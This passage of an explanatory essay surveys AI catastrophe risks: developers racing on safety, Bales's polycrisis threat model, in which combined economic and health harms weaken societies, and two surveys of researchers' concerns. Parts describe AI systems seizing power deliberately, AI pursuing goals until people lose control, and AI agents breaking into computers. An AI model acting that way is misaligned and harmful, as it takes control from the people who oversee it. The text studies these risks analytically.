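Making the companies pay for any damage would not help if $200 billion is all that each of them owns, because the disaster would already bankrupt them. A rule requiring the tests before release would work if it covered both companies. If they are in different countries, that would take an international agreement. Real companies have other reasons for caution, such as customers who avoid unsafe products and employees who don't want to cause a disaster, so the temptation may be smaller than in the example.

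Researchers disagree about how much time a company would lose by doing safety work. Kokotajlo expects that a company would fall more than three months behind if it did the work needed to make its AI trustworthy, and he fears that a six-month lag would be too long for defenders. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thinks six months would be fine, because even a very advanced AI would need years to build the physical means to take over. If he is right, a careful developer could fall six months behind and still help protect everyone.

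OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but ordinary carelessness would explain the breach as well as the race would. Buterin argues that racing is dangerous even when the most responsible company wins, because nobody could resist a single dominant AI if it turned out to have the wrong goals.

### When moderate harms combine

Economic disorder could also weaken a society's defences against other threats. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides this idea into three claims: AI will cause several different harms, the harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be a catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single country or company dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has unlimited ambitions, so his argument is meant to hold even if many of the usual fears about superintelligence are wrong.

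The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Bales thinks harms combine mainly by reducing a society's ability to respond. Inequality can produce a frustrated group who want to overthrow the elite and can draw on popular anger. Repeated emergencies use up staff and money, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people who can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes notice less of the harm and have less reason to stop it. False information makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

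Suppose a new virus is as contagious as measles, and Buterin's three defences together hold it to 0.8 new infections per case. Then a severe recession leaves people with no savings, and those who test positive go to work because they can't afford to stay at home. The defences now reduce the spread by a factor of only six, so each case leads to 2.5 more, and the virus could infect nearly 90% of the population. Neither the recession nor the virus would have been a catastrophe alone. Governments could prevent this by paying people to stay at home, as many did during Covid, but only if they could still raise the money.

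Bales describes three ways the combined harms could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Power could become concentrated in a few hands, competition could lead people to leave most decisions to AI systems that nobody controls, or AI could seize power deliberately. He argues that disorder makes a deliberate takeover more plausible. If people had already handed much of their power to AI, it would need less ability to take the rest and would risk less by trying.

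He aims only to show that this deserves attention, and he leaves out most of the ways AI could help. Harms can also offset one another. He notes that a dramatic accident might lead to strict rules that prevent worse accidents. A deep recession could slow data centre construction and give defenders more time. Without estimates of these effects, nobody can tell whether the harms would mostly add up or mostly offset one another.

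The idea of a polycrisis doesn't put economic failure first either, since Bales's list of harms includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. But it weakens the case for choosing one danger and ignoring the others. Spending on unemployment benefits could help contain an epidemic, and spending on banks' computer security could prevent a financial panic.

### What researchers expect

The best-known attempt to compare scenarios directly is a survey published in 2021 by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios included a superintelligent AI taking over, many AI systems pursuing easily measured goals until people lost control, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate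 misuse.

The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most had little confidence in their own estimates. None of the survey's scenarios had obedient AI causing a purely economic collapse. The closest was the one about easily measured goals, which combines competition with AI that doesn't quite do what people want. So the results don't show how coordination failure ranks against misaligned AI.

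In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, how much concern various outcomes deserved. About 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening economic inequality.

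The last two figures are almost the same, but the researchers may not have thought the two dangers equally likely or severe. Someone might worry about inequality because it seems nearly certain, and about engineered viruses because they could kill millions. Researchers who build AI also have no special knowledge of recessions or epidemics. Both surveys took place before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers, and those break-ins have probably changed some minds about hacking.
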